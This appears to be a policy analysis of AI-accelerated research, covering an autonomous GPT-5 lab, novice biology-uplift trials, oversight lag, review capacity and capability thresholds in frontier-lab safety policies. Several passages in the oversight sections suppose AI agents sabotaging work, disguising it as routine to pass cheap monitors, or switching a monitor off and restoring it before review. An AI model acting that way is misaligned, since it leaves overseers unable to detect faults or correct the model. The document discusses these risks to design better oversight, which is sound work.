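Performance jumped in the fourth round, but so many things changed at once that nobody can tell how much of the jump came from GPT-5's designs. It is also unclear how much GPT-5 contributed to the 40% saving. The winning mixture cost about 23% less per litre than the published recipe, mostly because it contained less bacterial extract and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. Ginkgo's standard procedure fixed the amounts of both in advance, so GPT-5's search probably contributed little to that part of the saving, though it is more likely to have produced some of the extra yield.

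Smith and colleagues believe they could not have worked at this scale and speed without an AI-driven laboratory. They may be right, but they compared their result with a published recipe, not with a human team or an ordinary optimisation program using the same robots. The experiment is good evidence that a general-purpose model can run a long search of this kind, but it did not measure how much faster the model is than the alternatives. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant, and OpenAI lists several, including the need for experienced people to improve the protocol and handle the reagents. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on twelve other proteins, the researchers could detect only nine.

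A plate usually spent 20 hours in the incubator, though some stayed for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. If every plate in a round had run at once, six rounds of incubation at 20 hours each would have taken five days, but the project took six months. Much of the remaining time was presumably spent preparing materials, fixing problems and waiting for machines.

Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one case, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, and the robots filled the plate with mixtures of two sugars that could not have produced any protein. The software had checked whether the robots could run the experiment, but not whether the experiment made sense, which is much harder to check.

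Other kinds of laboratory work are harder to automate than Ginkgo's, in which robots moved standard plates between fixed instruments. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) reports that existing automated platforms need scientists to configure the instruments and write the procedures, which limits the platforms to well-defined tasks with a single goal. It introduces AutoDNA, a system intended to remove that limit for work on DNA and RNA. Robots that follow written instructions and camera images could eventually handle less orderly work, but *LabVLA* (2026), a study of such robots, reports a substantial gap between their test scores and the reliability needed for real experiments, where equipment drifts, reagents vary and samples get contaminated.

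Some of the larger numbers in this area don't measure speed. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient, but this doesn't mean the experiment was 79 times as fast.

### Can AI replace laboratory skill?

If AI could replace years of training, many more people could do laboratory work, whether to cure diseases or cause them. AI already helps beginners a great deal with computer-based problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems relevant to biosecurity, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on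 three of the four tests with expert scores. The study was small, with 10 participants from outside science and engineering and 47 from within those fields. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

The advantage from AI almost disappeared in laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either only the internet or the internet plus the best models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

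This result is weaker evidence against AI's usefulness than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. People with AI did get further through most of the steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

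*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, and suggests that the models' mistakes partly explain why they didn't help participants more. In one task, participants first had to choose the right materials. The original analysis counted 56 of the people with AI as having requested the correct ones, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used them, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 ended up with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. People who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. Still, the paper finds that models from 2026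 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find a larger effect.

Biologists disagree about how much danger this poses. Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, dismisses many biosecurity scenarios as "speculative historical fiction about pathogens" and stresses that virologists work under institutional, local and federal rules. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, draws on about 15 years in and around biodefence to question how closely test scores track actual risk. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, are more worried. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

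Rasmussen's point about regulation is a good answer to people who think virologists are unregulated, but it is less reassuring about someone who evades the rules. The evidence so far favours the sceptics on the size of the effect, since the largest public trial found at most a modest benefit in laboratory work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit.

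These trials also tested beginners rather than the experienced scientists who do most biological research. Experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, so AI may speed up their lab work more than it does novices'.

### From the plate to the patient

A result from a tiny well on a plate may not hold in a larger vessel. The cheapest mixture from the Ginkgo project made about ten times as much protein per litre in small tubes as in the plates the robots used for screening, even with the same volume of liquid. Smith and colleagues attribute such differences largely to oxygen. An industrial tank would change the conditions again, and someone would have to build or book one to find out how.

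Some products can skip most of this. Ginkgo Bioworks was already selling the improved mixture when it announced the result, because a laboratory reagent doesn't have to go through clinical trials as a drug does. Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs, is one of the most advanced drugs to come out of AI-led discovery. Insilico Medicine used its software to pick the protein to target and design the molecule, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*.

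In an earlier 12-week trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20.3 ml. The confidence intervals for the two groups were wide and overlapped. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver toxicity or diarrhoea, and the investigators called for longer and larger trials, according to the medical journal AJMC.

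Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of the Phase 3 programme in July. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks. Even if every patient had started on the day of the announcement, the full results could not come before July 2027. Recruiting patients takes time, and regulators then have to review the results, so any approval is probably years away. AI may help to recruit patients or process the data, but it can't shorten the year needed to observe each patient's lungs.

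Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and another eight to test and approve. If AI cut discovery to one year, the whole process would take nine years instead of twelve. Making discovery four times as fast would therefore make the whole process only a third faster. AI could do more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, since a failed trial wastes years. One promising drug is too little evidence to know whether AI chooses better drugs.

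The slowest stages of medical research, clinical trials and approval, do little to slow misuse, because someone who wanted to make a weapon would not go through them.

### Stages that leave a physical trace

An overseer can most easily watch the stages at which someone has to buy, build or book something.

| Stage | What the work requires | Who might have a record |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Computing | The AI company, if it keeps logs |
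| Design | Computing, sometimes only the user's own | The AI company, or nobody outside the project |
| DNA synthesis | An order for DNA, or a machine that makes it | The DNA supplier or machine manufacturer |
| Experiment | Reagents, instruments and laboratory time | Suppliers, the institution or the cloud laboratory |
| Analysis | Computing | The AI company, if it keeps logs |
| Scale-up | Production equipment and bulk ingredients | Equipment makers and contract manufacturers |
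| Human trial | Doses, clinics and volunteers | Regulators, ethics committees and hospitals |

DNA synthesis and laboratory experiments are the most useful of these to watch, because a harmful project would usually need them and they come early enough for someone to intervene. Synthesis screening already checks DNA orders. Cloud laboratories could provide a fuller record, since the operator receives the instructions for each experiment as well as the booking. Smith and colleagues note that reagents and consumables, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. Purchases of supplies could therefore reveal a rise in activity that a count of employees would miss.

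Physical records have limits. A well-stocked laboratory may not need to order anything for its next experiment, and vaccine research and dangerous work use many of the same supplies. An invoice for 480 plates also doesn't show whether a scientist or GPT-5 chose what went into them.

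## Comparing the pace of research with the pace of oversight

Records of an experiment, whether invoices or computer logs, help an overseer only if someone reads them while there is still time to intervene. Oversight lag is the time from a change in the research until an overseer has learned of it, judged it and can act. A three-month lag matters little if the research barely changes in that time, but a lot if the company has replaced its best model by then. Anyone designing or judging an oversight regime therefore needs to measure both the oversight lag and how quickly the research changes.

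### The clocks on each side

- Research cycle: in Ginkgo's automated laboratory, the last three rounds of GPT-5's search for a cheaper protein recipe took two months, or about 20 days each. An AI agent can run a small software experiment overnight.
- Time between models: Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, as He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. The gaps were two and three months.
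- Time to evaluate: METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published its assessment a week later. An earlier pilot with four companies, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered a single month and came out 64 days after that month ended.
- Time to report: Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 that covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The newest information in it was 30 days old.
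- Time to write a rule: two US biology policies came out 441 and 549 days after the order that called for them.

A twelve-week evaluation that starts on the day a model is released will end at about the time the next model comes out. At the same rate, six to nine models would come out while officials spent 549 days on a rule. Outsiders are even further behind than this because companies use their best models internally before releasing them.

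A company can also measure its own lag, for example by tracking how long defects in AI-made work go undiscovered, broken down by severity. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) credits this measure to Chan and colleagues.

### Multiplying the lag by the speed

A simple formula estimates how much progress an overseer misses:

missed progress (in days at the old pace) = oversight lag (in days) × acceleration factor

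If research moves three times as fast as it used to, an overseer who is 60 days behind has missed as much progress as used to take 180 days. To miss no more than before, the overseer has to shorten the lag by the same factor, so a review that used to take 90 days would have to take 30.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and assessed Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, 113 days earlier. If research was moving at twice its old pace, those 113 days contained as much progress as about seven and a half months did before. METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. If they had, the public heard the warning almost four months late.

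The acceleration factor is less certain than the 113-day lag. With METR's looser range of 1.3 to 3, the missed progress could be from 147 to 339 days. The factor could also change during the lag. Cotra argues that acceleration may compound as better models speed up work on their successors. If the factor rose steadily from 2 to 3 over the 113 days, it would average 2.5, and the missed progress would be about 283 days.

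The result measures general progress, so an overseer can't use it to determine whether a particular dangerous ability appeared during the lag. The result also depends on who the overseer is. Anthropic's safety team could follow the models throughout, and METR had a private version of the report before it published anything.

METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic was moving in October on the same day as the review, only a week after METR's team had finished its work at Anthropic. The assessment drew on what the team could see while the research was going on, whereas the review started from a document about a past date. Even so, anything METR learned on its first day, 12 August, was 85 days old when the assessment came out.

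### Eighteen months to write two biology policies

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order set deadlines for three pieces of work, and officials missed all three.

| Work required | Deadline | Outcome | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised framework for screening synthetic DNA | 3 August 2025 (90 days) | Issued 5 November 2026 | 459 |
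| Revised policy on dangerous research | 2 September 2025 (120 days) | Issued 20 July 2026 | 321 |
| Strategy for research without federal funding | 1 November 2025 (180 days) | Left to a working group in July 2026 | 261 by then |

The last row comes from a footnote in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which says that a working group "will" explore further action on privately funded research.

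Biology has no reliable acceleration factor to multiply the lag by, but an overseer can divide the lag by the length of a research cycle. The DNA policy was 459 days late, which is long enough for about 23 rounds of the Ginkgo project at 20 days a round, or about 15 at the project's overall average of a month a round.

A published policy takes time to put into effect. The July policy gives agencies 180 days to write their own guidance, although NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the limit as 120 days. A new outside body will then have about 90 days to review each risky proposal. The DNA policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. The last stage will therefore take effect in October 2027, 889 days after the order. NIST still has to write the standards,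 and Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money to do it.

The government moved much faster when it only had to pause research. In June 2025 the NIH gave institutions until the end of that month, 56 days after the order, to check their federally funded projects for dangerous gain-of-function research (Elliott, 2025). The projects that institutions flagged were still on hold in July 2026. The slow rule-making therefore didn't let that work continue unsupervised, though it may have delayed some harmless research for over a year. The order included no similar temporary pause for DNA purchases, which continued under voluntary screening.

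The length of a lag also depends on the event it is measured from, so anyone quoting a lag should name that event. The policy on risky research that the order set out to replace had been due to take effect the day after the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness agency, shows that in April 2024 officials had set out a requirement to buy DNA from suppliers that carry out screening. Scientists demonstrated the underlying danger in 2002 by making poliovirus from synthetic DNA, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recall in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. Measured from that demonstration, the lag is 24 years.

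### More output than anyone can read

An overseer with immediate access to everything can still fall behind, because there may be too much to read. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 agents each write 50,000 words of code, notes and results a day, or 50 million words in total. A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute for six hours a day gets through 90,000 words, so reading everything would take about 556 reviewers. A team of ten could read 1.8% of the output, or 0.9% if the number of agents doubled.

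*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) uses much larger numbers. Ten thousand agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, would write roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand full-time readers could read about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. Lermen assumes that the number of agents grows 3.3-fold a year, in line with the world's AI computing capacity, which would raise the ratio to about a million in four years. If the number grew 2.5-fold a year, the ratio would reach about 400,000 in the same period.

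Lermen argues that people can follow this work only through summaries written by another AI system, and that these summaries will have to leave out more each year. Lermen doubts that a trustworthy system will be available, because research on making AI reliable is harder to automate than research on making it more capable. AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning could fail if automated researchers adopt designs that don't reason in words. People also tend to stop checking once a system has been right several times in a row.

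Even if Lermen's agents wrote only a hundredth as much, they would still produce 100 times what a thousand people could read. But people don't necessarily need summaries of all this output. The head of a human research group doesn't read every notebook, and overseers have other ways to decide what to look at.

One is to read a random sample. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which an auditor picks a piece of work and the people responsible explain it without help from AI. If they can't explain it, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it. One piece of work may include hundreds of agent runs, so the number of audits doesn't have to grow with the number of words. If a share *p* of the work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The first three rows below are from Bodkin and colleagues, and the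 last applies the same formula to a rarer fault.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The formula doesn't include the total amount of work. If a quarter of a company's projects have the problem, 17 audits will almost certainly reveal it, whether the company runs a thousand agents or a million. This is a good answer to Lermen where faults are common, but not where the concern is a single act of sabotage. A team that reads a random 1.8% of the output has a 1.8% chance of opening the file that contains the sabotage, and that chance shrinks if output grows and the team reads no more than before.

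Ranking by risk improves those odds. Lermen describes a Google DeepMind proposal in which monitors that are cheap to run pass uncertain cases to more capable ones. In the illustration, monitors could pass the most suspicious 1.8% to the ten reviewers, who would have time to read all of it. But if the monitors score one in ten harmful items as routine, the reviewers will never see those items. A model trying to hide something would also try to make its work look routine, so this method still needs the reliable automated overseer that Lermen doubts anyone will have.

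Overseers can also review the work at set stages, such as before a large training run or before staff start using a new model. This takes far fewer reviews than checking every file, but it can miss an agent that switches off a monitor and restores it before the next review. A review may also come too late. Bodkin and colleagues warn that a flaw trained into a model may be undetectable, and that fixing it means retraining the model. Overseers should schedule reviews by research progress rather than by date, because if the pace of research doubles, a quarterly review has to cover as many changes as six months used to produce.

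He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but by these figures the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers commented on only 21% of changes, down from 39%.

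This is the shift to automated checking that Lermen expects, and it did no obvious harm. The share of its changes that the company had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that it would not reveal slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. It is also weak evidence about sabotage, which would be designed to go unnoticed.

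AI review hasn't clearly reduced the burden on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with developers, found that those who used AI review were no less likely to struggle with the volume and pace. Some companies have abandoned human review. The same study quotes an instruction to agents at the software company StrongDM that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Frontier developers may be moving in the same direction. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

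### Three kinds of lag

Overseers may respond late to a change because they do not know about it, have not assessed it, or cannot act on it. Fixing one of these problems often does not help with the others.

The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons on 133 million contractor chats. Anthropic disclosed this in its August report, 15 months after the gap opened. Even a skilled outside evaluator could not have addressed the gap without knowing about it. Reporting duties help with problems that a company has noticed, but finding the rest requires someone with enough access to look for them.

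METR's work on Claude Mythos Preview shows that an overseer can know about a model without being able to judge it. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated that it could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The tests were too easy to measure the model well, so hearing about it sooner would have helped only if METR had used the extra time to build harder ones. More evaluators and advance agreement on what result counts as a warning would also help. Overseers also need time to read what developers publish. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's risk reports can run to 186 pages.

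Waiting can improve a judgement about a model's risks, but some of the evidence may come only from people already using the model. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim from February that its models posed very little risk of automating research in any field. METR said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any reports, after months of use, that the model had automated a key field.

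The US government knew about the danger of synthetic DNA and had judged it serious long before it could enforce a rule. More reports or better tests would not have shortened that delay. Overseers need legal authority, money and procedures in place before they have to use them. If they already have the power to pause work, they can use it while a detailed rule is being written.

Of the 113 days before METR's November review, 30 passed before Anthropic published its report and 83 more before METR published its judgement. Timing the two steps separately shows that faster evaluation could save more time than faster reporting. But METR has no power to stop a model, so Anthropic's executives would still have made the decision even if both steps had taken a single day.

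## Setting the thresholds that trigger action

A threshold is a stated level of capability, automation or speed at which agreed duties begin, such as informing a government or bringing in outside reviewers. If a company decides part of what a worrying result means in advance, it will lose less time arguing when one arrives. For automated AI research, a threshold can depend on what a model can do, how much of the work AI does, how fast the research progresses, or how the research system is set up.

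### What a model can do

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the most detailed public threshold for automated research. A company crosses this capability threshold when its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December.

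An advantage of capability thresholds is that evaluators can test a model before anyone relies on it. But this threshold is very high. If AI did everything except choose the research agenda, the company might do research many times faster without crossing it.

Lower thresholds are hard to measure. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set one at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but conceded that ruling it out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way around the problem when the duty takes little enough work that a company can perform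 it without being sure the threshold has been crossed.

The problem has since grown. A blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning models score too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

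### How much of the work AI does

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) proposes two thresholds that came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. A company has reached Threshold One, at which AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering", if giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers would.

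This definition avoids counting lines of code, but nobody will run either experiment. Roughly, a company meets it when AI has more than doubled what the staff get done, because losing the AI would then be worse than losing half the staff. Anthropic is well past this threshold if Cotra's estimate of a tenfold boost is right, but only just at it if the boost is twofold, the median that heavy users reported in the company's survey. Clymer and colleagues suggest watching how much code agents write by themselves, whether they can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them.

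A company reaches Threshold Two when AI agents could improve rapidly to catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help. Clymer and colleagues spell out each part:

- "Rapidly" means within about a year.
- "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
- "Little compute" means less than 100 times what leading developers use to train a model at the time.
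- "Little human assistance" means no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills.

Developers should have two safeguards in place by each threshold. By Threshold One, they should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe, even if agents do most of that work. They should also have tools to detect agents seriously misusing computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. Both safeguards have to withstand agents that try to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

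By Threshold Two, developers should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used only inside the company. They should also have security strong enough to stop people and AI systems from stealing critical software.

Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and they give no metric for Threshold Two because they doubt that anyone can specify the right evidence in advance. They also think Threshold Two may never be crossed. They warned in April 2025 that most safety practices take over two years to prepare, so a company that started that month would not be ready until after April 2027. If Anthropic has already passed Threshold One, a rule requiring it to begin preparing at that threshold would have come too late.

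Simpler measures of AI's share of the work can lead to a very different conclusion than measures of speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of Anthropic's merged code. The company would therefore have crossed a threshold set at half of merged code, but by its own estimate it would not have crossed one set at double the speed.

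### How fast progress runs

Anthropic can also cross its threshold through "dramatic acceleration", even if its models can't replace its staff. Anthropic sets several conditions:

- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three model generations.
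- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, so together they improve ninefold. Doubling the rate fits two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). A company just below the threshold would still be moving extremely fast, since an acceleration factor of 1.9 would give a 65-fold improvement.

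The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and readers asked whether that meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress. Under Cotra's assumptions, with computing power and software contributing equally, doubling researchers' productivity would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

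How the current pace compares with the fastest earlier period also matters. Suppose a company once sustained 1.2 times its usual pace without much help from AI. If it now moves at 1.9 times its usual pace, that is only about 1.6 times its earlier best, well short of a doubling.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have used similar measures. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework addressed "models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress" (quoted in Clymer et al.). Its example of substantial acceleration was twice the 2020–2024 rate. A separate level covered AI that could fully automate, at about the same cost, the work of any Google team improving AI.

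Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model reached the "High" level if it helped every researcher, compared with 2024, as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It reached the "Critical" level if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. Waiting for proof of a sustained fivefold pace is risky, because three months at that pace produce as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, so these thresholds are examples of how to write one and may no longer be in force.

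### How the system is set up

A threshold can also depend on who approves changes and whether the research loop runs without people. In 2024 a group of international scientists called for a red line under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without "explicit human approval and assistance". Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. Requiring assistance as well as approval makes the line stricter, because someone who only clicks "approve" is not assisting.

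Jackson's blog post for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, addresses how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement (RSI) and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Under the institute's loose definition, an agent that improves the training code for a customer-service model is doing routine development. If the resulting model replaces the agent and starts rewriting the training code, the process becomes RSI.

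That definition is broad, so a rule that applied to every closed loop would cover a lot of ordinary work. A more useful rule might also consider how many rounds the loop can run before a person reviews it, how much computing power it can use, and whether it can change its own monitoring. Overseers could check much of this against the lists of permitted AI actions that Chan and colleagues recommend, without estimating any rate of progress. But those lists may not match what agents can do.

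Each kind of threshold can fail in different ways:

| What the threshold measures | How it can be late | How it can give a false alarm | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Research speeds up long before AI can replace the staff | The model does well on tidy tests but badly on real projects | Test the model with poor tools or little effort |
| AI's share of the work | AI takes over a few crucial decisions, which barely changes its share | AI writes a lot of code that nobody needed | Count people as leading work that agents do |
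| Speed of progress | The trend is clear only after several faster models exist | One unusually large model raises scores | Pick a fast reference period or leave out internal models |
| How the system is set up | People still approve changes but no longer understand them | An agent repeatedly tunes a tiny, harmless model | Add an approval step that nobody takes seriously |

### METR's two reviews of Anthropic

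METR accepted Anthropic's February claim of very little risk, but only because of later evidence. It judged the evidence in the company's risk report inadequate. It criticised the design of the staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which anticipated changes by Anthropic, again judged the evidence inadequate.

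The more important criticism was that Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Evidence that a model can't do a researcher's whole job is little help in estimating how much faster it makes the researcher. METR recommended that Anthropic also report evidence that would give earlier warning.

Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold before the next report, and its *Risk Report* (2026) of August lists the change. In its review of that report, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what METR called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". These findings are compatible, since an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the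 relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. Cotra, who had read METR's separate assessment of the pace in October, thought that Anthropic had crossed it by early November.

Anthropic's position changed in just over two weeks. In a 26 October filing for its stock-market listing, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

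Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. It is good that the policy lets a company act on what it expects, because benchmark trends show a faster pace only after the research behind it has happened. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it had redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment.

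Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development, use AI to search those records for signs of trouble, test its models' alignment systematically, and improve how it tests its safeguards. It also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

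A risk report must have an external review if it covers a model past the threshold and has significant redactions. But this rule applies only once Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. In August the company had not reached that conclusion, so the rule did not require METR's review, which later questioned Anthropic's judgment. METR could do the review because Anthropic chose to allow it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can also request a review, but Mowshowitz reported in August that it had not done so.

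### When the estimate is close to the cut-off

METR's later estimate from Anthropic's benchmark index was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating the interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true factor was above 2. Whether Anthropic counts as having crossed a cut-off at 2 therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. The table shows how high the estimate would have to be under three possible rules, assuming the same relative uncertainty.

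| Rule | Estimate at which the duty begins | Result at 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Act unless the whole interval is below 2 | About 1.4 | Act |
| Act if the best estimate is at least 2 | 2.0 | Don't act |
| Act only if the whole interval is above 2 | About 2.5 | Don't act |

The choice of rule moves the effective threshold from 1.4 to 2.5, which matters far more than whether the policy's stated threshold is 1.9 or 2.1. Anthropic requires only that AI's role in the doubling be "plausible", but does not say how sure it must be that the doubling has occurred.

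The best-estimate rule is often wrong when the true factor is close to the threshold of 2. With this much uncertainty, a true factor of 2.3 would produce an estimate below 2 about one time in five, and a true factor of 1.7 would produce one above 2 about one time in seven. The real error rates are probably higher, because the interval leaves out disagreements about which models and dates to use. A rule should therefore specify the index, the models and the reference period before anyone sees the result.

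How sure an overseer needs to be before acting depends on the action. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the factor is above 2. Acting is worthwhile if a missed warning would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm (60/40). An outside review easily meets that condition, because an unnecessary one takes some staff time and carries some risk of leaks. The condition is harder to meet for halting a company's main training run, because an unnecessary halt would do far more harm.

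### Earlier and graded triggers

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), proposes that officials specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff away from that activity. It could use them instead to run existing models and build new applications, or for research that makes automation safer or helps society withstand the risks.

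This approach has the advantage of targeting particular activities, so a company could keep automating harmless work. Fist and colleagues are wary of slowing AI too early because they expect it to bring large benefits, including economic growth and new cures. In their most worrying scenarios, jumps in ability as large as that of Claude Mythos happen every week or even every day, and they say that "paced" research might still be much faster than today's. This suggests a threshold far above a factor of 2. They leave the levels to later analysis, so officials could not yet apply the rule.

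A regime can avoid putting all of its weight on one number by starting cheap duties early and expensive ones late. Anthropic itself says that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. For illustration, such a scheme might look like this:

| Duty | When it begins | Result at 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Give a government body the estimate and the method in confidence | The interval reaches 1.5 | Required |
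| Have an outsider review the evidence | The best estimate reaches 1.5 | Required |
| Show that safeguards are adequate before training a much stronger model | The whole interval is above 2 | Not yet required |

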